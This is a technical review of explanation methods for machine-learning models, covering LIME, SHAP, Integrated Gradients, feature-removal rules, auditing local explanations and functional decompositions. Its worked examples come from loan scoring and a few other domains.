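Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a version that uses average loss. Suppose an explanation's loss is within $\varepsilon_0$ of a ground-truth model's on the original data, but at least $\delta$ higher on average in some region. If a share $\lambda$ of the data moves into that region, the explanation's excess loss is at least $\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, moving a fifth of the data produces an excess loss of at least 0.09. This bound is more useful than a worst case at a single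 point because it shows how large a population change is enough to expose the error.

Li concludes that one should combine several explanations, which a language model writes in words, instead of relying on one. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because a combined explanation also produces one prediction per input. If it is simpler than the model being explained, it has its own region of error and the same bound applies. Li also reports experiments in which combined explanations gave better predictions, which is a separate argument for combining them.

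### Model recovery

If no explanation is best everywhere, users need another way to choose a method. Han and colleagues propose a test they call **model recovery**. If the model belongs to the class of simple models, some setting of the method's noise should make the explanation exactly equal to the model.

Suppose a lender uses the linear score $3x_1+2x_2$, and an applicant has the features $(0.2,\,1)$. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $(3,2)$, the weights of the score. The other five methods return $(0.6,\,2)$, each weight times the applicant's value for that feature, which Han and colleagues count as a failure.

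The multiplication happens because these five methods use a simple model $g(\xi)$ that takes the noise as its input, where $\xi_i=1$ means that feature $i$ has the applicant's full value. Going from $\xi_1=0$ to $\xi_1=1$ adds 0.2 to the first feature and therefore 0.6 to the score. Applying $g$ to the altered input $x_\xi$ instead changes the linear weights to $(3,2)$. Integrated Gradients then becomes the average gradient without the multiplication, and gradient times input becomes the gradient. The loan applicant at $(1,1)$ gets the same weights either way because both her features equal 1.

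This also reveals a gap in the unification. The paper's definition requires $f$ and $g$ to take the same kind of input and agree on the altered inputs, and the paper rejects LIME's published version as true function approximation for this reason. With the linear score, the unmodified methods reach zero loss at weights of $(0.6,\,2)$, although $0.6x_1+2x_2$ is the wrong formula. So their losses aren't valid by the paper's definition, and they belong in the table only if one reads $g$ as a model of the noise.

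It is also debatable whether $(0.6,\,2)$ is a failure. These weights reproduce the score exactly for every mask, and they correctly state how much each feature contributes relative to zero. An applicant needs these amounts to see what makes up her score, but she needs the rates to see the effect of a small change. Model recovery favours the rates regardless of which the user needs. The test also gives no information about the models for which people most need explanations, since a lender with a linear score could publish its weights.

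Han and colleagues use a sine function to show a different problem with on/off methods. The score $\sin(\pi z)$ is 0 both at savings of $z=1$ and with savings switched off, so an on/off method gives savings no weight, although the score rises to 1 at $z=1/2$. Applying $g$ to the altered input doesn't help, because the method never evaluates the score at the values in between. This failure isn't limited to high frequencies, although the paper says it is. The scores $\sin(\pi z/6)$ and $\sin(5\pi z/6)$ both equal 0 when savings are off and 1/2 at $z=1$, so no on/off method can distinguish them.

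### Advice by type of data

Han and colleagues base their recommendations on model recovery. For continuous features, they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. For yes/no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They find no suitable existing method for other discrete features, such as number of dependants, and suggest designing one by choosing a discrete noise distribution. Within each group of methods, the user still has to decide which neighbourhood suits the question.

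The advice doesn't cover mixtures of the three feature types, although a loan application usually contains all of them. It also doesn't account for the type of model. In a tree ensemble with continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad are zero almost everywhere, so C-LIME is the only unmodified method on the recommended list that would be useful.

The recommendation for yes/no features also has a gap, because multiplying by a mask can switch a feature off but never on. If an applicant has no guarantor, coded as 0, every altered input also has no guarantor, so even a linear model's weight for that feature can't be recovered. Choosing a baseline in which every feature value differs from the applicant's fixes this, but the attribution is then relative to that baseline.

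The framework is more convincing as a way to design new methods. For example, adding a penalty for each nonzero weight to SmoothGrad's loss gives an explanation with fewer features. With a penalty of 2 per feature, the loan applicant's $(1.25,\,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$, because dropping savings adds only $1.25^2\approx1.56$ to SmoothGrad's loss, which is less than the penalty it removes.

### Each method wins its own test

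Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 observations of countries between 2000 and 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 random test points.

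They first computed seven of the methods twice, once with a standard software library and once by minimising the loss in the framework. The two versions of each method were very similar. This mostly checks the algebra and the code, since the equivalences already have proofs. They also held back a fifth of the altered inputs to test each fit, because an explanation can overfit a small sample. This precaution is routine in machine learning, but they had not found it in existing LIME software. In a second experiment, with linear models, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights while the other five methods recovered weights times inputs, as predicted.

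The third experiment is the most informative. Han and colleagues ranked the features with each method, then altered the lowest-ranked ones to see how little the prediction changed. They either set those features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, averaging over 100 random draws of the noise. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The pattern was similar when Han and colleagues altered the highest-ranked features instead.

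This pattern has a simpler cause than the no-free-lunch theorem, which Han and colleagues use it to illustrate. They saw the same pattern across models, including linear regression, for which $d(f,\mathcal G)=0$ and the theorem places no constraint. In the linear example at $(0.2,\,1)$, setting the first feature to zero changes the score by 0.6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the score by about 1.2 on average for the first feature and 0.8 for the second. So $(0.6,\,2)$ ranks the features correctly for the zeroing test, and $(3,2)$ ranks them correctly for the noise test.

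The networks may not have been strongly non-linear either. On the HELOC data, all three had a test accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. The experiment is therefore good evidence that amounts and rates give different rankings, but weaker evidence about how the choice of neighbourhood matters for strongly non-linear models.

The result is still a serious problem for benchmarks of explanations. Many of them delete features and rank methods by the change in output, which favours methods that also work by deletion. A high score shows that a method suits the benchmark's alterations, which is useful only if the user cares about the same alterations. For example, a benchmark that sets an applicant's savings to zero doesn't help her if she wants to know the effect of saving slightly more.

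### Stating and extending the neighbourhood

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises users of local approximations to report the neighbourhood where the explanation is valid and how well it fits there, for instance with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the simple model reproduces. The loan applicant's LIME weights $(0.73,\,0.73)$ have an $R^2$ of 0.84 over the neighbourhood used to fit them.

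Users can tell from $R^2$ whether the fit is poor, but not whether the neighbourhood suits their question. In the opening example, the second lender's score matches this one on every mask, so its $R^2$ is also 0.84, yet a slightly better payment history lowers the second lender's score.

The altered inputs can also come from real data. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes several variants of LIME that do this. DLIME finds the neighbourhood by clustering the training data, while MAPLE and SLISE select nearby data points. This avoids testing the model on invented applicants, but unusual applicants may have few real neighbours.

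Measuring how well an explanation holds can take a lot of computation, even over a clearly stated neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* starts with a standard that considers only altered inputs to which the linear explanation gives the same score as the original. Calculating the error exactly under this standard is PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. The paper therefore uses the average error over the whole neighbourhood. A small average error guarantees that an explanation meets the original standard, but some explanations that meet it have a large average error, so the search can miss them.

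Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison beyond input features. In Datamodels, the on/off switches decide which training examples to include, and a linear model uses those choices to predict the trained model's output for one test input. This is LIME with training examples in place of features, but it takes far more computation because each new selection of examples requires training the model again. Similar methods switch a network's internal components on and off. The choice of neighbourhood matters in these cases too, since removing one training example from a full dataset measures a different effect from adding it to a small one.

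### What it costs to audit a neighbourhood

Even if a lender states a neighbourhood, applicants may not trust the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many decisions an outside auditor has to see to check it. In their setting, an explanation is a region around a person and a simple classifier that should match the model's decisions there. For example, "everyone with savings and income in these ranges is rejected". The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but can't run the model. She wants to estimate how many of the explanations are wrong for more than a tolerated share of the people in their region.

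The answer depends mainly on the **locality** $\lambda$, the smallest probability that a random person falls in an explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor may need a sample size roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. For almost any population and any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which a smaller sample gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. This is true even for explanations as simple as the example above. They also give a procedure that works with a sample size of the same order in $1/\lambda$.

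Intuitively, the auditor can't check an explanation if nobody else in the sample falls in its region. The harder part of the proof shows that she can't make up for this by pooling weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct random models for which a handful of people per region gives no information about the overall error rate.

The share of people in a region shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If ten features are independent and evenly spread, a region that covers a tenth of each feature's range contains one person in ten billion. A larger region makes auditing easier but may make a simple explanation inaccurate. In one example, people lie on three concentric spheres, and the model accepts everyone except those on the middle one. For any person on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people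 in the ball or covers at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion.

The spheres are an artificial example, and the lower bound concerns the hardest case for each auditor. The auditor also needs so much data in large part because it has to wait for suitable people to appear in the sample. A regulator who can run the model on realistic inputs inside a region needs only about 1,000 of them to estimate the local explanation's error there to within three percentage points, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise see giving auditors more access to the model as the only way forward. They add that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an accurate local explanation can still mislead in other ways.

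This weakens the remedy proposed by Günther and colleagues, in which the developer vouches that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Applicants may have no practical way to check that assurance without access to the model.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave out Shapley methods because it is unclear which region such an explanation describes. The framework of Han and colleagues specifies the region. The loan applicant's KernelSHAP explanation describes her own input and three masked versions of it, and her Integrated Gradients explanation describes a line. If savings and payment history vary continuously, the probability that another applicant falls exactly on one of those points, or on that line, is normally zero. An auditor therefore cannot verify either explanation from other people's decisions, however many are available, and has to run the model on the altered inputs.

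## What it means to remove a feature

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all remove features, which so far in this report has meant resetting them to a baseline value. Most models can't run with an input missing, so every method that removes features needs a replacement value, and many take it from other examples in the data. The choice of replacement can determine whether a feature the model never uses gets any credit.

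### Three choices behind 26 methods

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by a removal rule, a model behaviour and a summary. The removal rule $F(x_S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. It must equal $f(x)$ when no feature is missing, and it must not depend on the values of missing features. The behaviour can be a quantity such as a single prediction or the model's error over a dataset. The removal rule and the behaviour together define a value function, which has $2^n$ values for $n$ features. The summary condenses these values into one number per feature or a short list of important features.

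There are three main removal rules. If $\bar S$ is the set of removed features, they are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{baseline:}\quad &F(x_S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}),\\ \text{marginal:}\quad &F(x_S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\\ \text{conditional:}\quad &F(x_S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a lender wants to remove income when explaining a model's output for an applicant with large savings. **Baseline removal** sets her income to a fixed value, such as zero. **Marginal removal** averages the model's output over the incomes of all applicants. **Conditional removal** averages it over the incomes of applicants with the same savings, who probably earn more than most. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

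The table shows six of the methods. PredDiff is short for Prediction Difference Analysis. A permutation test shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error grows.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | baseline (zero) | one prediction | remove each feature alone |
| LIME for images | baseline (such as grey) | one prediction | fit a linear model |
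| KernelSHAP | marginal | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SHAP as first defined | conditional | one prediction | Shapley value |
| PredDiff | conditional | one prediction | remove each feature alone |
| Permutation test | marginal | error over the dataset | remove each feature alone |

Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and Covert and colleagues tried more than 60 new combinations. The classification also helps explain why two methods disagree. For the loan score $x_1\cdot x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, occlusion gives $(1,1)$ and Baseline Shapley gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ because they use different summaries; they are otherwise the same. A third summary, which adds each feature alone to the baseline, would give $(0,0)$.

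Covert and colleagues prove that a linear fit like LIME's can produce all three of these summaries, depending on how it weights the masks. Fitting the linear model only on the full input and the inputs that lack a single feature gives occlusion. For the loan applicant, the formula $-1+z_1+z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the on/off switches, is exactly right on those three inputs, and its coefficients are $(1,1)$. The same fit would solve the problem with occlusion in Han and colleagues' framework if their linear models had a constant term.

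The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are not among the 26 methods, because they change features gradually instead of removing them. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 class covers a different set of methods, since it requires only that an explanation be a constant plus one term for each feature present. The class includes DeepLIFT, which doesn't remove features, but not the permutation test, which doesn't explain individual predictions. Two versions of SHAP can have the same form but give different attributions because they remove features differently.

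The five choices that Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state overlap with these three. The removal rule and the behaviour correspond to their value function and reference, and the weights on the masks correspond to their distribution of altered inputs. Their other two choices, the path and the conservation rule, apply to gradient and backpropagation methods. Sarpong and Commey cover only explanations of single predictions, so they don't need a choice of behaviour.

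Some methods don't fully remove a feature. LIME for tabular data replaces a yes/no value with its opposite, so the replacement reveals the original. Blurring an image removes fine detail but leaves large objects, such as mountains, recognisable.

The three main rules sometimes coincide. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that marginal and conditional removal are the same if the features are independent. For a linear model, marginal removal is the same as baseline removal with the average person as the baseline. The hard cases are therefore datasets with dependent features, including most data about people.

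### A feature that copies another

Suppose a model has two yes/no features and its output is $f=x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$, and both values are equally common. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to compare the two rules that draw on data. For the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1, against an average of 1/2, and the value functions are as follows:

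| Available features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is available. Marginal removal then draws $x_1$ from everyone, which gives an average of 1/2. Conditional removal draws it from people with $x_2=1$, all of whom also have $x_1=1$.

With marginal removal, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are $(1/2,\,0)$. With conditional removal, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the SHAP values are $(1/4,\,1/4)$, and $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

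Marginal removal has a different fault, because it can run the model on combinations of features that nobody has. To find the output when only $x_1$ is available, it runs the model on $(1,0)$ as well as $(1,1)$, though only the second occurs in the data. This does no harm for $f$, which ignores $x_2$. But the model $11x_1-10x_2$ has the same output as $f$ for everyone in the data, and its marginal SHAP values are $(5.5,\,-5)$, while its conditional SHAP values are still $(1/4,\,1/4)$. The marginal values are so large because they depend on the model's outputs for combinations that don't occur.

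No complete attribution method can avoid both faults. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every input that can occur, so an attribution that depends only on such inputs must be the same for both. By the dummy property, the second entry must be 0 because the first model ignores $x_2$, and the first entry must be 0 because the second model ignores $x_1$. The attribution is therefore $(0,0)$, but completeness requires a sum of 1/2. This argument doesn't use the Shapley formula, so replacing the Shapley value with another complete summary wouldn't help.

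Occlusion with conditional removal, which PredDiff approximates, is one such summary. It gives $(0,0)$ here because each feature can be recovered from the other. It always gives zero to a feature that the model doesn't use, and it never runs the model on impossible inputs. However, a user who sees two zeros may conclude that neither feature matters. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero attributions to correlated features that are important as a group.

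### The case for each rule

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Real features may influence each other, but the output depends only on those numbers. If someone sets a few of them by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and marginal removal computes the resulting average output. The argument doesn't require knowing how savings and income affect each other in the world.

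Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used marginal removal only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think that marginal removal is the right choice, and that efforts to approximate conditional removal more closely make SHAP worse.

In one of these efforts, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extend KernelSHAP to dependent features. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But they take the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, which makes $(1/2,\,0)$ a wrong explanation of the model $x_1$. Greater accuracy by that standard therefore can't settle which rule is right.

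Aas and colleagues also propose summing the attributions of dependent features and reporting one number per group, which avoids much of the dispute. For a linear model whose groups are independent of each other, both rules give the same group totals. In the copied-feature example, the total is 1/2 under both rules, but the user no longer learns which of the two columns the model reads.

Covert and colleagues give a better argument for conditional removal. A credit model usually estimates the probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about the applicant, so $F(x_S)$ is naturally read as the probability of repayment given only $x_S$. By the laws of probability, this must be the average of $f$ over people who share the values $x_S$. In the copied-feature example, suppose $f$ is the correct probability of repayment. Everyone with $x_2=1$ repays, so someone who knows only that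 $x_2=1$ should predict repayment with probability 1, but marginal removal gives 1/2.

Conditional removal is provably the only rule consistent with the data distribution in this sense. Baseline removal is consistent only with an imaginary population in which everyone has the baseline values. One version of TreeSHAP, which averages over a tree's branches in proportion to how much of the data follows each one, isn't consistent with any population.

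The proof relies on reading $f$ as an estimate about the world, and a user who wants to know how the program calculates its score has no reason to read it that way. Covert and colleagues accept this. They note that conditional removal can make a feature look important even when the model doesn't use it, and say that other rules may be preferable for studying the model's mechanism. The two arguments are compatible because one is about what the program does with its inputs and the other is about the information the features contain.

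Conditional removal is also much harder to carry out, because it needs a separate conditional distribution for every set of available features. Looking up people with exactly the same values fails for continuous features, because usually no one matches. Researchers therefore assume a normal distribution, train a generative model to fill in the missing features, or train a second model that accepts missing features. Each approach adds its own errors to the explanation.

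### Tests on loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the process behind the data. Two of the co-authors, Lundberg and Lee, had originally defined SHAP with conditional removal.

A linear model shows how conditional removal shares out credit. Take $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal removal gives $(1,2,3)$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, conditional removal gives

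$$\bigl(1,\;2+\rho/2,\;3-\rho/2\bigr).$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5.

Chen and colleagues also show that conditional removal credits unused features in real data. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model didn't use body mass index, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with the features that the model did use. The researchers suggest this could help detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developer left out, but they acknowledge that checking correlations directly can also find proxies for that feature.

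The loan test used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. It ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with marginal removal. This is weak evidence for marginal removal, because the test favours it by design. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i])$, which is exactly how much the score falls when feature $i$ moves to its average. The test therefore doesn't show that marginal removal would help applicants with changes they could actually make.

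The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because conditional removal gives credit to genes that Lasso dropped.

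But marginal removal worked about as well once Elastic Net replaced Lasso. Elastic Net is a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds. So the gene experiment supports training a different model at least as much as it supports conditional removal.

The copied-feature example shows why this works. The model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the same outputs as $x_1$ for everyone in the data but splits the weight equally between the two features. Both rules give it the attribution $(1/4,\,1/4)$. This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two rules always give different Shapley values when features are dependent.

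Like *Asymmetric Shapley values*, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge, but it builds that knowledge into the removal step. It also separates each feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the copied-feature example, changing $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$ or the output, so the attribution is $(1/2,\,0)$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, changing $x_2$ does change the output, so the attribution is $(1/4,\,1/4)$, and all of $x_2$'s share is indirect.

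That distinction matters to an applicant, who can change her real income but can't change only the lender's record of it. If earning more also lets her save more, marginal removal leaves out part of the benefit. Including that part requires knowing which features cause which, and the model and its training data normally aren't enough to determine that.

### Features that help a model without predicting the target

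Conditional removal can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use. In the opposite case, the model depends on a feature that has no association with the target. Statisticians call such a feature a **suppressor** because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

Suppose applicants have savings of 0 or 1, with equal chance, and only those with savings of 1 repay. Each applicant also has a 1/2 chance of having received a one-off payment of 1, independently of their savings. The lender sees the bank balance $x_1$, which is savings plus payment, and the payment $x_2$. The model $x_1-x_2$ predicts repayment perfectly. The payment is a suppressor, because people who received it are just as likely to repay as people who didn't.

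For an applicant with savings of 1 and no payment, the input is $(1,0)$ and the output is 1, against an average of 1/2. Marginal SHAP gives $(0,\,1/2)$. Her balance is average, so all the credit goes to the payment feature. Conditional SHAP gives $(1/4,\,1/4)$, because knowing either feature alone leaves the expected score unchanged and knowing both raises it by 1/2. Baseline removal doesn't avoid the problem either. With a zero baseline, the attributions for someone who has savings and received the payment are $(2,\,-1)$.

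*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reviews a line of work in which Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and co-authors treat such credit as an error. In 2022, Wilming and co-authors proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Several studies, first of linear models and later of non-linear ones, have found that popular attribution methods break this rule by crediting suppressors.

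The rule conflicts with another common requirement, that a feature must get a nonzero attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. The applicant at $(1,0)$ and a baseline of $(1,1)$ differ only in the payment, and their outputs are 1 and 0. If the payment got no credit, no other feature could explain the difference.

It also seems wrong to call the payment uninformative, because it determines who repays among people with a balance of 1, even though it doesn't help predict repayment on its own. The rule can even exclude every feature in a model. If people repay exactly when two independent yes/no features differ, and each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, then neither feature alone is associated with repayment, although together they determine it.

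The rule is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements are associated with a disease than to an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on. Without it, the scientist could waste years on a gene that the model uses only to correct for noise in another measurement. The auditor should want to see such features, which are called suppressors, because the model relies on them.

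In images, a watermark that covers part of an object could act as a suppressor, since a good classifier might use it to work out what lies underneath. Clark and colleagues tested whether this explains why attribution maps highlight watermarks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In another, it appeared on half of each class, so it could act only as a suppressor. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

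They then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to test pictures with and without the watermark. All five strongly highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. Its presence explained over 45% of the variance in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether it had helped to predict the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network.

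So suppression doesn't seem to be the main reason for the highlighting. Clark and colleagues attribute it to the watermark's visual prominence. A black baseline may also contribute, at least for Integrated Gradients, because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, and bright pixels are far from black. Consistent with this, the methods gave the watermark much less importance when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels.

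An auditor therefore can't conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network learned to use it. The auditor learns more by changing how often the watermark appears in each class and measuring the network's accuracy again. The networks trained with mostly watermarked dogs ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar test pictures, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The other networks showed no comparable drop.

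## Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The Shapley value and occlusion condense the $2^n$ outputs of a removal rule into one number per feature, so very different models can end up with the same numbers. A **functional decomposition** keeps more of the information. It writes the model as a constant, plus a function of each single feature (a main effect), plus interaction functions of pairs, triples and larger groups:

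$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

This equation alone doesn't determine the components, because one can add something to a main effect and subtract it from an interaction. **Functional ANOVA** (short for analysis of variance) settles the matter with a recursion. If $F(x_S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are available, then

$$f_S(x_S)=F(x_S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x_T).$$

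The constant is the model's output with no features available. A main effect is what one feature adds to the constant. An interaction is what remains of the output for a group of features after subtracting the constant and the components of every smaller group within it.

For example, let savings and payment history each be 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of each other. The loan score $x_1\cdot x_2^2$ then splits as follows for the applicant at $(1,1)$:

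| Available features | Average score | Component | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | constant | 1/4 |
| savings | 1/2 | main effect of savings | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| payment history | 1/2 | main effect of payment history | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| both | 1 | interaction | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 |

The name comes from the fact that the variances of the components add up to the variance of the model when the features are independent. Here the score has a variance of 3/16, and the two main effects and the interaction each contribute 1/16.

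### From components to Shapley values

At any one input, the components are the amounts $c_T$ from the proof of the Shapley theorem. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. They also have a direct formula:

$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(x_T).$$

For a pair, this is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The applicant's interaction is therefore $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac14$, as in the table. The two definitions agree because under both, the components inside $S$ sum to $F(x_S)$ for every $S$, and only one set of numbers does that.

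The Shapley value gives each feature its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

Savings and payment history each get $1/4+1/8=3/8$. Together they account for the 3/4 of a point between the applicant's score and the average.

With a zero baseline instead, the constant and both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. The Shapley values split this interaction equally, giving each feature 1/2. So the same formula can be all interaction or mostly main effects, depending on how one removes features.

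### Dividing an interaction unequally

Integrated Gradients divides the same interaction 1:2. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such differences by expanding the model in a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a product of powers, such as $c\,(x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')^2$, and is zero when any of its features is at baseline. The terms that contain exactly the features in $S$ therefore sum to the Harsanyi dividend of $S$ under baseline removal. They prove that fourteen attribution methods compute weighted sums of these terms and differ mainly in the weights.

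In their example, a scene classifier outputs $3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$ for "study room", where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value of the book is $3+2/3$. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each. These attributions add up to 9, although the output is 5.

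The loan score is a single Taylor term with exponents 1 and 2. The Shapley value does not depend on the exponents, while Integrated Gradients divides the term between the features in proportion to their exponents, which is the exponent rule of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The second lender's score has two terms, $3x_1x_2$ and $-2x_1x_2^2$, which add up to the same interaction of 1 for the applicant. Only a method that treats the terms separately can give different attributions for the two lenders' scores.

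Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging the weights. A main effect should go entirely to its own feature, an interaction should go only to the features in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three, but occlusion violates the third. These principles don't determine how large each share should be. For the loan score with a zero baseline, both $(0,1)$ and $(1/2,\,1/2)$ satisfy them. Like completeness, they are relevant only if the user wants to divide a total.

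The Taylor account also requires a smooth model, so for ReLU networks Deng and colleagues replace each unit with a smooth approximation. The recursion uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees.

### Every removal rule is a decomposition

Each removal rule determines a decomposition, and vice versa. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that any value function produces exactly one decomposition, through the Harsanyi dividend formula, if it equals $f(x)$ when all features are available and otherwise depends only on the available ones. Conversely, any decomposition defines a value function $F(x_S)$, which is the sum of the components whose features all lie in $S$. Choosing a value function for SHAP therefore amounts to choosing what counts as a main effect and what counts as an interaction.

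The model $x_1$ with a second column $x_2$ that always equals $x_1$ shows what is at stake in that choice. At the input $(1,1)$, the components are:

| Removal | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Under conditional removal, the unused column has a main effect because it reveals the value of the other column. The interaction is negative because whichever column is added second provides no new information. This interaction reflects redundancy in the data, since the model does not combine the two columns.

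Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, extend the correspondence beyond Shapley values to any method that removes features and takes a weighted sum of the results. Such methods include occlusion and retraining the model without a feature. They prove that every functional decomposition comes from some removal rule. Some of these decompositions are useless, such as one that puts the entire model into the joint interaction of all the features. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, that decomposition would give the unused feature $x_2$ half of the credit.

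Gevaert and Saeys therefore state axioms about the model instead of the game. Under one axiom, a feature must not appear in any interaction if the model only adds its effect to the rest. Conditional removal violates this axiom even for $x_1+x_2$. If the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then at $(1,1)$ each main effect is 1.5 and the interaction is −1. In general, the interaction is $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$ for a correlation of $\rho$; the paper gives $\rho$ because it uses the wrong conditional averages. Gevaert and Saeys present the axioms as descriptions of a method's behaviour, not as requirements, because some users want to count indirect influence.

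### What one number per feature hides

In the earlier example of a score with a guarantor and collateral, the guarantor had a Shapley value of 1, although dropping it would have raised the applicant's score. With a baseline of neither, the main effects are 3 for the guarantor and 4 for collateral, and the interaction is −4. The guarantor's Shapley value is its main effect plus half the interaction, or $3-2=1$. The components also show why the guarantor lowers her score. It adds 3 on its own, but combining it with collateral subtracts 4.

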